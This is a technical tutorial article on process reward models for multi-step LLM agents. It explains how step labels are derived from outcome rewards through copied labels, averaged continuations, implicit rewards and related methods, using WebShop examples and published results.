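# Process reward models for multi-step LLM agents: Q-values, averaged rewards and propagated outcome rewards as step labels

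## Agents, delayed rewards and the value of a step

A large language model (LLM) agent works on a task over several turns. At each turn, the model reads what the environment shows, then writes some reasoning and a command. Many training environments return a single score, the outcome reward, when the episode ends. A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that scores every step. Training a PRM requires a label for each step, and for agents, researchers usually compute these labels from outcome rewards. They use several labelling schemes, which estimate different quantities.

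### One episode, one score

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. An agent might handle it in seven steps:

1. Search for "black and blue sneakers".
2. Open the page of a leather pair.
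3. Go back to the search page.
4. Search for "waterproof sneakers black blue".
5. Open the page of a rubber pair.
6. Select the colour black and blue.
7. Buy.

The purchase ends the episode, and the shop computes the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{matched attributes} + \text{matched options} + \mathbf{1}[\text{price within limit}]}{\text{requested attributes} + \text{requested options} + 1}$$

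The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the score for a product of the wrong kind, such as plant-based meat in place of butter. The sneaker instruction contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. If the rubber pair has hard soles but meets every other requirement, the reward is 3/4.

Step 2 wasted a click, but step 3 undid it, and the leather pair's page may have led the agent to the better query in step 4. The agent lost the missing quarter of the score in steps 5 and 7, when it opened a hard-soled pair and bought it without reading the description. The score of 0.75 doesn't show what each step contributed. Researchers in reinforcement learning (RL), the study of learning from rewards, call this the credit assignment problem. It gets harder as episodes get longer. Zhang (2026) reviews 69 papers on the problem in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and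 puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. If one score covers a whole run, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct calls after it.

### States, actions and returns

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, sets the problem out as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice, and counts each turn as one action. The terms are:

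- The **state** $s_t$ is the history before turn $t$, meaning the task and all earlier observations and actions.
- The **action** $a_t$ is everything the model writes in that turn, reasoning and command together.
- The **policy** $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. For an LLM agent, the policy is the model itself.
- The **trajectory** $\tau$ is the full sequence of observations and actions in one episode.
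- The **return** $G_t$ is the sum of all rewards from step $t$ onwards. A **discount factor** $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later.

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

If the only reward is a score $R$ at the last step $T$, the return from step $t$ is $\gamma^{\,T-t} R$. With $\gamma = 1$, every step of the sneaker episode has a return of 0.75. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is still 0.75 at step 7 but only about 0.40 at step 1.

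The history stands in for the true condition of the environment, which the agent sees only in part. Papers differ on how predictable the environment is. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, assume that an action in a given state always has the same effect, which holds in WebShop, while Choudhury allows for unknown and random effects.

### What a step is worth

The policy's Q-value is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the current policy then carries on:

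$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

Averaging over the actions that the policy might take gives the value of the state. The advantage is the difference between the two, so it measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\right], \qquad A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

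The optimal Q-value, $Q^{*}(s,a) = \max_{\pi} Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, assumes that the best possible policy carries on instead.

Suppose a results page lists a leather pair that meets only the price limit and a rubber pair that meets every request, and the agent is equally likely to open either. On the leather pair's page, the current policy buys at once in 80% of cases and scores 0.25. In the other 20%, it goes back, finds the rubber pair and scores 1. The policy's Q-value for opening the leather pair is therefore 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. On the rubber pair's page, the policy selects the colour in 60% of cases and scores 1. In the other 40%, it doesn't select it and scores 0.75, so the Q-value for opening the rubber pair is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. The value of the results page is the average of 0.4 and 0.9, or 0.65.

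| Action on the results page | $Q^{\pi}$ ($\gamma = 1$) | $A^{\pi}$ ($\gamma = 1$) | $Q^{*}$ ($\gamma = 1$) | $Q^{*}$ ($\gamma = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the leather pair | 0.40 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Open the rubber pair | 0.90 | +0.25 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Opening the leather pair is a serious mistake for this agent, because it tends to buy whatever it has opened. A perfect agent always goes back and buys the rubber pair, so without discounting the mistake doesn't lower its expected reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, opening the leather pair is worth less even for a perfect agent. The purchase is two steps away from the rubber pair's page ($0.9^2 = 0.81$) but five steps away from the leather pair's page ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$), because the agent must first return to the search page, search again and open the rubber pair.

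Both kinds of Q-value obey a Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values of the actions that can follow it. For the policy's Q-value, the equation takes the mean over next actions $a'$ in the next state $s'$, with the policy's own probabilities as weights:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')\Big]$$

For the optimal Q-value, it takes the maximum:

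$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\Big]$$

At the last step, an action's value is just its reward. On the leather pair's page with $\gamma = 0.9$, buying is worth 0.25 and going back is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. Discounting the larger value once more gives the 0.59 in the table. Xi and colleagues use a simpler setting, where actions have predictable effects and there is no reward before the end. Without discounting, the mean equation in that setting reduces to $Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$, so an action is worth as much as the state it leads to.

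### Outcome models, process models and human labels

An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts the outcome reward of a whole trajectory, while a process reward model (PRM) scores its intermediate steps. Early PRMs were built for mathematics and trained on human labels. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake in model-written solutions to grade-school problems. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and all later ones as incorrect, which produced 9,856 labels. Using the PRM instead of an ORM to choose among sampled solutions reduced the share of wrong final answers only slightly, from 14.8% to 14.1%.

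*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and 800,000 human labels (positive, negative or neutral). This time the PRM did clearly better, picking a correct solution for 72.9% of questions from recent science and mathematics exams, compared with 63.8% for the ORM. The two models had different training data, but the PRM also did better in a controlled comparison on smaller models, where a large PRM replaced the human annotators.

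Both projects labelled steps by locating the first mistake. That works if a mistake spoils the steps after it. Uesato and colleagues built this assumption into their instructions, which defined a major mistake as a step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. But many agents routinely undo steps. Xi and colleagues describe a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then presses "back". They also describe an agent that has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there, even though leaving looks like a move away from the goal.

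For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 tool-using agent runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. Across the four task sets, 4% to 14% of the steps in successful runs were incorrect, and 26% to 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports that agents fully recovered from 655 of 729 faulty tool calls in one group of runs, though its sampling does not support an estimate of the recovery rate for agents in general.

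Some agent errors, however, cannot be undone. Fan and colleagues reverse the usual contrast, arguing that a reasoner can often backtrack, while an agent may send a wrong email or delete a file that somebody needs. Whether an agent can undo its errors depends on the environment; in WebShop, for example, only the purchase is irreversible.

People can still label agent steps, but they need extra conventions. Fan and colleagues added the neutral label so that necessary exploration would not count as an error, and they marked every step that depends on an error as incorrect until the agent corrects the error. With these rules, two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps. *When to Intervene?* (2026) records an error, the agent's recognition of it and its recovery as separate events. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set of computer-use runs, labels only key steps, 346 in all, because redundant actions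 were too hard to identify reliably.

A Q-value measures how much reward to expect after a step, so nobody has to judge whether the step itself was correct. A harmless wrong click scores nearly as well as a right one. Choudhury accordingly defines an agent's PRM as the policy's Q-value.

### Three text environments

Much of the evidence on agent PRMs comes from small open models in a few text environments, and three of these recur.

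- **WebShop** is the shop described above, with a graded reward between 0 and 1. Papers report either the average reward or the success rate, the share of episodes with a reward of exactly 1.
- **ALFWorld**, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, consists of household tasks in text, such as heating an object and putting it in a given place. The outcome reward is binary.
- **ScienceWorld**, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *ScienceWorld*, has 30 kinds of elementary-school science tasks, such as testing whether a fork conducts electricity. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the agent meets required and optional subgoals.

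Expert trajectories average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 10.1 in ALFWorld and 14.4 in ScienceWorld, according to *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024). These episodes are short compared with the 100-turn runs that Zhang describes.

### Training on the agent's own trajectories

Training usually begins with **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, which teaches the model to reproduce the expert's actions in expert trajectories. Self-training starts when the agent generates its own trajectories. The procedures below differ mainly in how they use the outcome reward.

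**Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT)** keeps only successful attempts and fine-tunes on them. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions per problem, discarded the wrong ones and near-duplicates, and added the rest to the training data. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model did not improve, which the team attributes to its less varied solutions. RFT also ignores failures and imitates every step of a successful attempt, including wasted clicks.

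**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** learns from pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on a preferred and a rejected response without a separate reward model or an RL loop. Song and colleagues carried the method over to whole trajectories and called the result **exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO)**. Their agent attempts each training task, and they pair its attempt with the expert's whenever the rewards differ. For a task $u$ with better trajectory $e_w$ and worse trajectory $e_l$, the loss is

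$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w \mid u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_l \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l \mid u)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this round of training and $\beta$ controls how far the new policy may drift from it. Minimising the loss makes the better trajectory more likely and the worse one less likely.

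**Proximal policy optimization (PPO)**, by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is an online RL method, which means that the current policy keeps generating fresh data. It raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. The advantage estimates $\hat{A}_t$ come from a learned state-value model, the critic. With $\rho_t$ as the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

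$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

The clipping, often with $\epsilon = 0.2$, removes the incentive to move far from the old policy in one update.

Song and colleagues compared these procedures on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives average reward multiplied by 100. "Unseen" means test tasks with variations that were not in the training data.

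| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

Learning from failures helped in all three environments. Song and colleagues blame PPO's collapse in ALFWorld on unstable optimisation with a binary reward. The collapse occurred with one implementation on one 2023 model, so it is weak evidence of how far online RL can go with agents.

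**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

which applies to every token in it. If four attempts at the sneaker task score 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, an attempt with 0.75 has an advantage of zero. The useful second search and the careless purchase then both go without any correction.

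A PRM can give these procedures a separate signal for each step. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a PRM scores every reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. Choudhury has a PRM rank two candidate actions in the same state and trains the agent on the resulting pairs.

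## Giving every step the final reward

The simplest way to turn one outcome reward into step labels is to copy it. If a trajectory of $T$ steps ends with reward $R$, the propagated-outcome label of step $t$ is

$$y_t = R \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T$$

The label is unrelated to backpropagation, the algorithm that computes a neural network's gradients, despite its name. A discounted variant, $y_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} R$, gives smaller labels to steps further from the end. When the only reward comes at the end, this variant equals the return $G_t$. Neither version needs human annotators or extra episodes, so 1,000 episodes of ten steps yield 10,000 labelled steps.

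Many of these labels look wrong. In the sneaker episode, the useful second search and the careless purchase both get 0.75. *QLASS* (2025), which proposes a different label, describes an ALFWorld agent that had to cool a lettuce and put it on the countertop. The agent did so, then opened and closed the fridge until it ran out of steps. If such a run gets a final reward of 0, its useful actions get the same label as its pointless ones. In a successful run, a needless detour gets the full reward. The expert labels from Fan and colleagues include correct steps in failed runs and incorrect steps in successful ones, so both errors occur in practice.

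### What a model learns from copied labels

A PRM gives one score to each pair of state and action, even if episodes that pass through the pair end differently. Suppose $n$ episodes take action $a$ in state $s$ and end with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The squared error of the score $f(s,a)$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(s,a) - R_i\big)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the score with the smallest error, which is the mean of the rewards. As $n$ grows, the mean approaches the expected reward:

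$$f^{*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right] = Q^{\pi}(s,a) \quad (\gamma = 1)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that generated the episodes. The copied label is therefore a noisy estimate of the policy's undiscounted Q-value that is right on average. The discounted variant likewise estimates the discounted Q-value. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) derived this for solutions marked 1 or 0, where the expected reward is the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer.

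In the shop example, ten episodes in which the policy opens the leather pair might produce eight labels of 0.25 and two of 1. Their mean is the Q-value, 0.4, though no single label equals it.

Averaging doesn't remove every apparent error, however. If an agent always recovers from a wasted click, the click's undiscounted Q-value is as high as that of a direct route, and more data will not change that. Discounting lowers the click's value, and so does a tight step limit, because the agent may run out of steps before it can buy anything.

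The Q-value also depends on the policy that produced the data. If the training set mixes expert trajectories with the agent's own, the model learns the average outcome of the mixture, which may be too high for states that the agent handles badly.

Yu and colleagues tested their model by using it to guide a search. At each step, a language model proposed several continuations of a partial solution, and the search kept those with the highest predicted value. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the search solved 78.7% of puzzles while examining 20 candidates per step. The same language model solved 11% when it wrote out its most likely answer without a search. A value model trained on copied labels can thus be useful, at least for puzzles that take only a few steps.

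### When the noise averages out

The size of the noise depends on what happens after the step. If actions have predictable effects and there is no discounting, the final reward can be written as

$$R = Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} A^{\pi}(s_k,a_k)$$

The label's error at step $t$ is the sum of the advantages of all later actions. Each advantage is zero on average, so the errors don't bias the label, but their variances add up. This variance is therefore largest at the first step and zero at the last. On the leather pair's page, buying has an advantage of −0.15 and going back +0.6, which gives the label for opening the pair a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging over nine episodes reduces that to 0.1.

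With only one episode for each choice on the results page, the rubber pair gets a higher label than the leather pair 80% of the time, the same label 12% of the time and a lower label 8% of the time. This is a mild case because little can go wrong after that choice. In a run of 100 turns, the label for an early step depends on dozens of later decisions.

Averaging requires several episodes that pass through the same state. Attempts at the same task share their first state, but an LLM agent's state includes the whole history, along with its own reasoning, so two attempts rarely match exactly after the first turn or two. If a history occurs only once, the copied label is the best fit to the training data, and a large network can memorise that label even when it is wrong.

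The method relies on generalisation. A network that gives similar scores to similar histories in effect averages their final rewards. From hundreds of different products, it might learn that agents which buy without reading the description tend to score badly. Short episodes in a uniform environment such as WebShop suit this learning. Long runs through varied websites or codebases provide fewer comparable cases, and a run with 100 labelled steps still has only one outcome, so it adds less information than 100 independent labels would.

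### The same copying in GRPO

GRPO doesn't train a reward model, but it spreads credit in the same way, by giving every token in an attempt the same advantage. *SAEPO* (2026) notes that this ranks attempts against each other without distinguishing the contributions of tokens within an attempt. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) points out that if every attempt at a task earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. The policy then learns nothing about any step from that task.

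The argument about averages applies here too. A failed attempt makes its good actions less likely, but across many attempts a good action succeeds more often than the alternatives, so the updates make it more likely overall. Apart from the effects of normalising within a group, the expected update is the one the true advantages would give. The drawback is again variance, which the agent must produce fresh attempts to average out.

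More detailed rewards do not always improve training. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) trained a model on mathematics with step scores from a fixed, publicly available PRM. The model stopped putting its answers in the required box, and accuracy fell to 4.3%. Adding the outcome reward did not prevent the collapse. When the same PRM was used only to provide a baseline subtracted from the outcome reward, training matched ordinary GRPO. Copying the outcome reward to every step is crude, but a policy can't raise a verified final reward just by writing steps that a PRM scores highly.

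### Implicit process rewards

*QLASS* includes the propagated-outcome label as a baseline in its own comparison of labels, and for this baseline it cites Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. Their method also uses only outcome rewards, but it doesn't copy them to the steps. It trains a language model $\pi_\theta$, starting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and defines the score of a complete response $y$ as a log-likelihood ratio:

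$$r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Training raises this score for correct responses and lowers it for incorrect ones. One version treats $\sigma(r_\theta(y))$ as the predicted probability that the response is correct, and another applies the DPO loss to pairs of responses. A language model generates text piece by piece, so the log-likelihood of a response is a sum over its steps, and the score splits up accordingly:

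$$r_\theta(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The term $r_t$ is the implicit process reward of step $t$. Suppose a correct solution has four steps. Copying the final reward labels every step 1. An implicit PRM might instead score the steps 0.1, 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4, for a total of 1.2 and a predicted probability of success of 77%. The outcome label constrains only the total, so the model can divide it unevenly among the steps. A test of copied rewards is therefore not a test of implicit PRMs, although the citation in *QLASS* suggests that it is.

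The running total $q_t = r_1 + \dots + r_t$ has an interpretation as a value:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{\,r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right]$$

This holds because $e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Averaging it over the reference model's continuations cancels the reference probabilities of those continuations, and their probabilities under $\pi_\theta$ sum to 1, which leaves the ratio for the first $t$ steps.

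So $q_t$ is a kind of average of the final scores that the reference model's continuations would receive. It gives extra weight to high scores, so it lies between the mean and the maximum. A step's implicit reward, $q_t - q_{t-1}$, measures how much the step changed this value, whereas a model trained on copied labels predicts the value itself.

The formula is an algebraic identity that holds for any two language models, trained or not, although Yuan and colleagues present it as a guarantee that the model learns Q-values. It relates the step rewards to the model's own scores for complete responses, and whether those scores reflect real success has to be tested empirically.

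The team trained implicit PRMs on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight sampled solutions each, then used them to choose among up to 64 solutions from each of three other models. The DPO version reached an average accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for a PRM trained on step labels from sampled continuations. The cross-entropy version reached 48.4% and needed about 1/39 of the computation that the step-label PRM needed for data collection and training. A third version, trained with a loss called KTO, reached only 45.7%. Training the implicit PRMs further on step labels did not improve them.

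### Implicit step rewards for agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the idea to agents under the name **iStar**. Their method trains the implicit PRM $\pi_\phi$ and the agent's policy side by side. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at each task.
2. The outcome rewards sort the attempts into better ones, $\tau^{+}$, and worse ones, $\tau^{-}$.
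3. The PRM trains on pairs of these trajectories with a DPO loss, using the agent's previous version $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as the reference model.
4. The PRM scores each action, and the agent trains on a combination of step scores and outcome rewards.

An action's reward is the log-likelihood ratio for everything the agent wrote in that turn, given the history $s_t$:

$$r_\phi(s_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

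It is positive if the PRM makes the action more likely than the old policy did. The preference model compares the sums of these rewards over two trajectories:

$$P(\tau^{+} \succ \tau^{-}) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{t} r_\phi(s_t^{+},a_t^{+}) - \sum_{t} r_\phi(s_t^{-},a_t^{-})\right)$$

Liu and colleagues take this as proof that the method learns a step-wise reward function. But training uses only the sum of the step rewards in each trajectory, so a single pair doesn't show which step made the difference. The PRM has to learn that from many pairs, in which some actions are common in better trajectories and rare in worse ones. It therefore depends on generalisation, as does a model trained on copied labels.

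For the policy update, iStar normalises the outcome rewards across the attempts and the step rewards across all their actions, then adds the two:

$$A(a_t) = A^{\text{episode}}(\tau) + \alpha\, A^{\text{step}}(a_t)$$

The first term is the advantage that GRPO copies to every step, and the experiments set $\alpha$ to 1. The step rewards therefore adjust the copied signal without replacing it. The table shows averages over three runs, with the reported spread, for agents built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. In the puzzle VisualSokoban, the agent sees an image and must push boxes onto targets. RLOO is closely related to GRPO and compares each attempt with the mean of the others.

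| Training | WebShop success (%) | WebShop score | VisualSokoban success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 89.3 ± 2.8 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 87.6 ± 4.7 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME (implicit rewards per token) | 81.5 ± 1.8 | 91.3 ± 0.6 | – |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 93.6 ± 1.0 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

The gain over plain RLOO is about nine points in WebShop and five in VisualSokoban. In an ablation, computing the implicit rewards per token lowered WebShop success from 89.1% to 82.0%. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages lowered it to 81.3%. The ablation used one run per setting, and the full method varied by several points between runs, so the exact ranking of these variants is uncertain.

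The third test was SOTOPIA, where agents pursue social goals in conversation and another language model grades them from 0 to 10. When the agent talks to GPT-4o in hard scenarios, the score rises from 6.68 with GRPO to 7.16 with iStar. That is an improvement of about 7%, which the paper reports as "up to 48%". When the agent talks to a copy of itself, the score rises from 7.92 to 8.06, or about 2%, which the paper reports as 14%. The gains in the two environments with checkable goals are better evidence for iStar.

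### Reading an advantage off a trained model

Developers who train a model with RL already have the two models that a log-likelihood ratio needs, the one from before training and the one from after. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to score agents' steps without training a PRM, and calls the score the **progress advantage**.

Their starting point is a common form of RL that maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, with $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty. The best policy under this objective satisfies

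$$\pi^{*}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde{Q}^{*}(s,a) - \tilde{V}^{*}(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

where the tildes mark values that include the penalty. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = \tilde{Q}^{*}(s,a) - \tilde{V}^{*}(s)$$

The right-hand side is an action's advantage under the best penalised policy. The result also holds in unpredictable environments, because the Q-value averages over what might happen next. Earlier work interpreted the same ratio as a step's reward, which is valid only if actions have predictable effects.

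The derivation assumes that RL has found the best policy for its objective. Oh and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly check this for public models. The advantage is also based on the rewards used in the model's general training, which may differ from the task's rewards.

One test used the score to pick one of eight attempts by the same agent. The table gives the success rates for Qwen3.5-9B. ThinkPRM-14B is a PRM trained on reasoning data. The last row shows the success rate that perfect choices would achieve.

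| Choice of attempt | Multi-turn tool calls (BFCL) | WebShop | Office-style tasks (AgentDojo) | Airline service (τ²-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | 38.5 | 26.4 | 89.0 | 64.8 |
| Single most likely attempt | 42.5 | 21.0 | 94.8 | 60.0 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 40.0 | 33.0 | 88.7 | 58.0 |
| Progress advantage | 42.5 | 42.0 | 91.8 | 72.0 |
| Perfect choice | 48.0 | 49.0 | 94.8 | 78.0 |

The progress advantage did well in WebShop and the airline tasks. In the other two, sampling eight attempts and choosing among them was no better than using the model's single most likely attempt. The team also chose the best way to combine token scores for each task, though they report that one fixed rule still beat the other scoring methods.

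In a controlled experiment, the progress advantage worked much better with the right reference model. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban puzzles and used the progress advantage to pick one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. With the true starting model as reference, it picked a successful attempt every time. With an earlier checkpoint from the same model family, it beat a random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. Developers often don't release the exact starting model, so outside users may have to use the weaker reference. All of these tests score finished attempts, and none uses the scores to train an agent.

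### Credit without correctness

Implicit PRMs can score steps differently, but their training still spreads the correction evenly. The loss depends only on the sum of the step rewards, so its derivative is the same for each of them. For the cross-entropy version, with label $l$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_t} = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{k} r_k\right) - l \qquad \text{for every } t$$

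If a solution fails, training lowers the scores of the faulty step and the correct steps by the same amount. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call this uniform assignment and argue that it does not tie a step's credit to whether the step is correct. They make the same criticism of labels from sampled continuations, which measure how likely success is after a step.

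Their alternative, **learnable credit assignment (LCA)**, assumes that a chain of reasoning is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. The PRM predicts for each step $t$ the probability $p_t$ that the solution contains an error by that point. A weighted sum combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\,p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,p_j/\alpha}}$$

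Training compares $\hat{p}$ with the known outcome, so it needs no step labels. A lower temperature $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the coefficient in iStar, gives more weight to the most suspicious steps. For predictions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, a plain average gives 0.40, while the weighted sum gives 0.54 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.87 with $\alpha = 0.2$. Using the maximum alone did not work because the model could predict the outcome from the complete solution, so it learned to score only the last step and gave the earlier ones a meaningless constant score.

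Jia and colleagues tested LCA on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first error in a mathematical solution. With a 7-billion-parameter model, LCA reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy on correct and faulty solutions) of 40.2, compared with 32.5 for an implicit PRM trained on the same data. The implicit PRM scored higher on the benchmark's hardest set of problems, 25.1 to 19.9. LCA was also better at choosing among sampled solutions, with an average accuracy of 55.2% against 49.6%. Sampled step labels reached 53.8% in this comparison, above the implicit PRM, but had scored below it in the original experiments, so the ranking evidently depends on the training data and the base model.

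The critique is strongest when the goal is to locate errors. A value estimate does this poorly, because a sound step in a hopeless position scores low. But an agent in training needs to know which action leads to more reward, so the expected outcome is the relevant quantity. The weakest-link assumption also fits agents badly, since they can often undo a mistake. Jia and colleagues say a modified version can handle backtracking, but their experiments cover only mathematics, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work.

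## Averaging the outcomes of several continuations

A copied label is noisy because most steps have only one recorded ending. If developers can return the environment to an earlier state, they can collect several endings for the same step. The averaged-outcome label of step $t$ is the mean final reward over $N$ continuations that start just after the step:

$$\hat{Q}_N(s_t,a_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^{(i)}$$

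The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the agent on a task and record the trajectory.
2. Restore the environment and the agent's history to the point just after step $t$.
3. Let a policy finish the episode $N$ times, with random sampling so that the continuations differ.
4. Average the $N$ final rewards.
5. Do the same for the other steps. The last step simply takes the episode's own reward.

Suppose the shopping agent has just opened the leather pair, and five continuations score 0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The label is their average, 0.4, which happens to equal the policy's Q-value. Another five continuations might average 0.25 or 0.55.

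If the policy $\pi$ finishes the episode and there is no discounting, each $R^{(i)}$ has an expected value of $Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$ by definition. The mean of $N$ such rewards has the same expected value and converges to it as $N$ grows, as *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026) sets out for reasoning steps. An averaged reward is therefore a Monte Carlo (random-sampling) estimate of the policy's Q-value, although *QLASS* reserves the term "Q-value" for a label based on the best continuation. A copied reward also estimates the policy's Q-value, with $N = 1$.

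### Noise and cost

With a binary reward and a success chance of $p$, the standard error of the label is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At $p = 0.25$, the standard error of the average is about 0.22 for 4 continuations and 0.11 for 16. Halving the error always takes four times as many continuations.

Errors of this size can reverse a comparison between two actions. If one action succeeds 25% of the time and another 50%, labels from four continuations each rank the worse action higher in 13% of cases and tie the two in another 22%. A PRM that generalises across similar steps averages out some of this noise. Tracking the precision of each label can also help. One success in 4 and four in 16 both give 0.25, but the second label has half the standard error. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats each label as a count of successes out of $N$ because a model that fits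 only the ratio may overfit to sampling noise.

Running the continuations takes many extra turns. In a 15-step episode, a continuation from step $t$ takes about $15 - t$ more turns, so running one from each of the first 14 steps takes about 14 + 13 + … + 1 = 105 turns, seven times as many as the episode itself.

| Continuations per step | Continuations in total | Extra turns | Standard error at $p = 0.25$ |
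|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 105 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 56 | 420 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 224 | 1,680 | 0.11 |

The agent could instead complete 28 fresh episodes in the same number of turns as four continuations per step. Copying each episode's reward to all its steps would then give 420 labeled steps. Those steps would cover more situations, but few of them would share a state. The number of turns needed for continuations also grows with the square of the episode's length. In a 100-turn run, four continuations per step would take about 19,800 turns.

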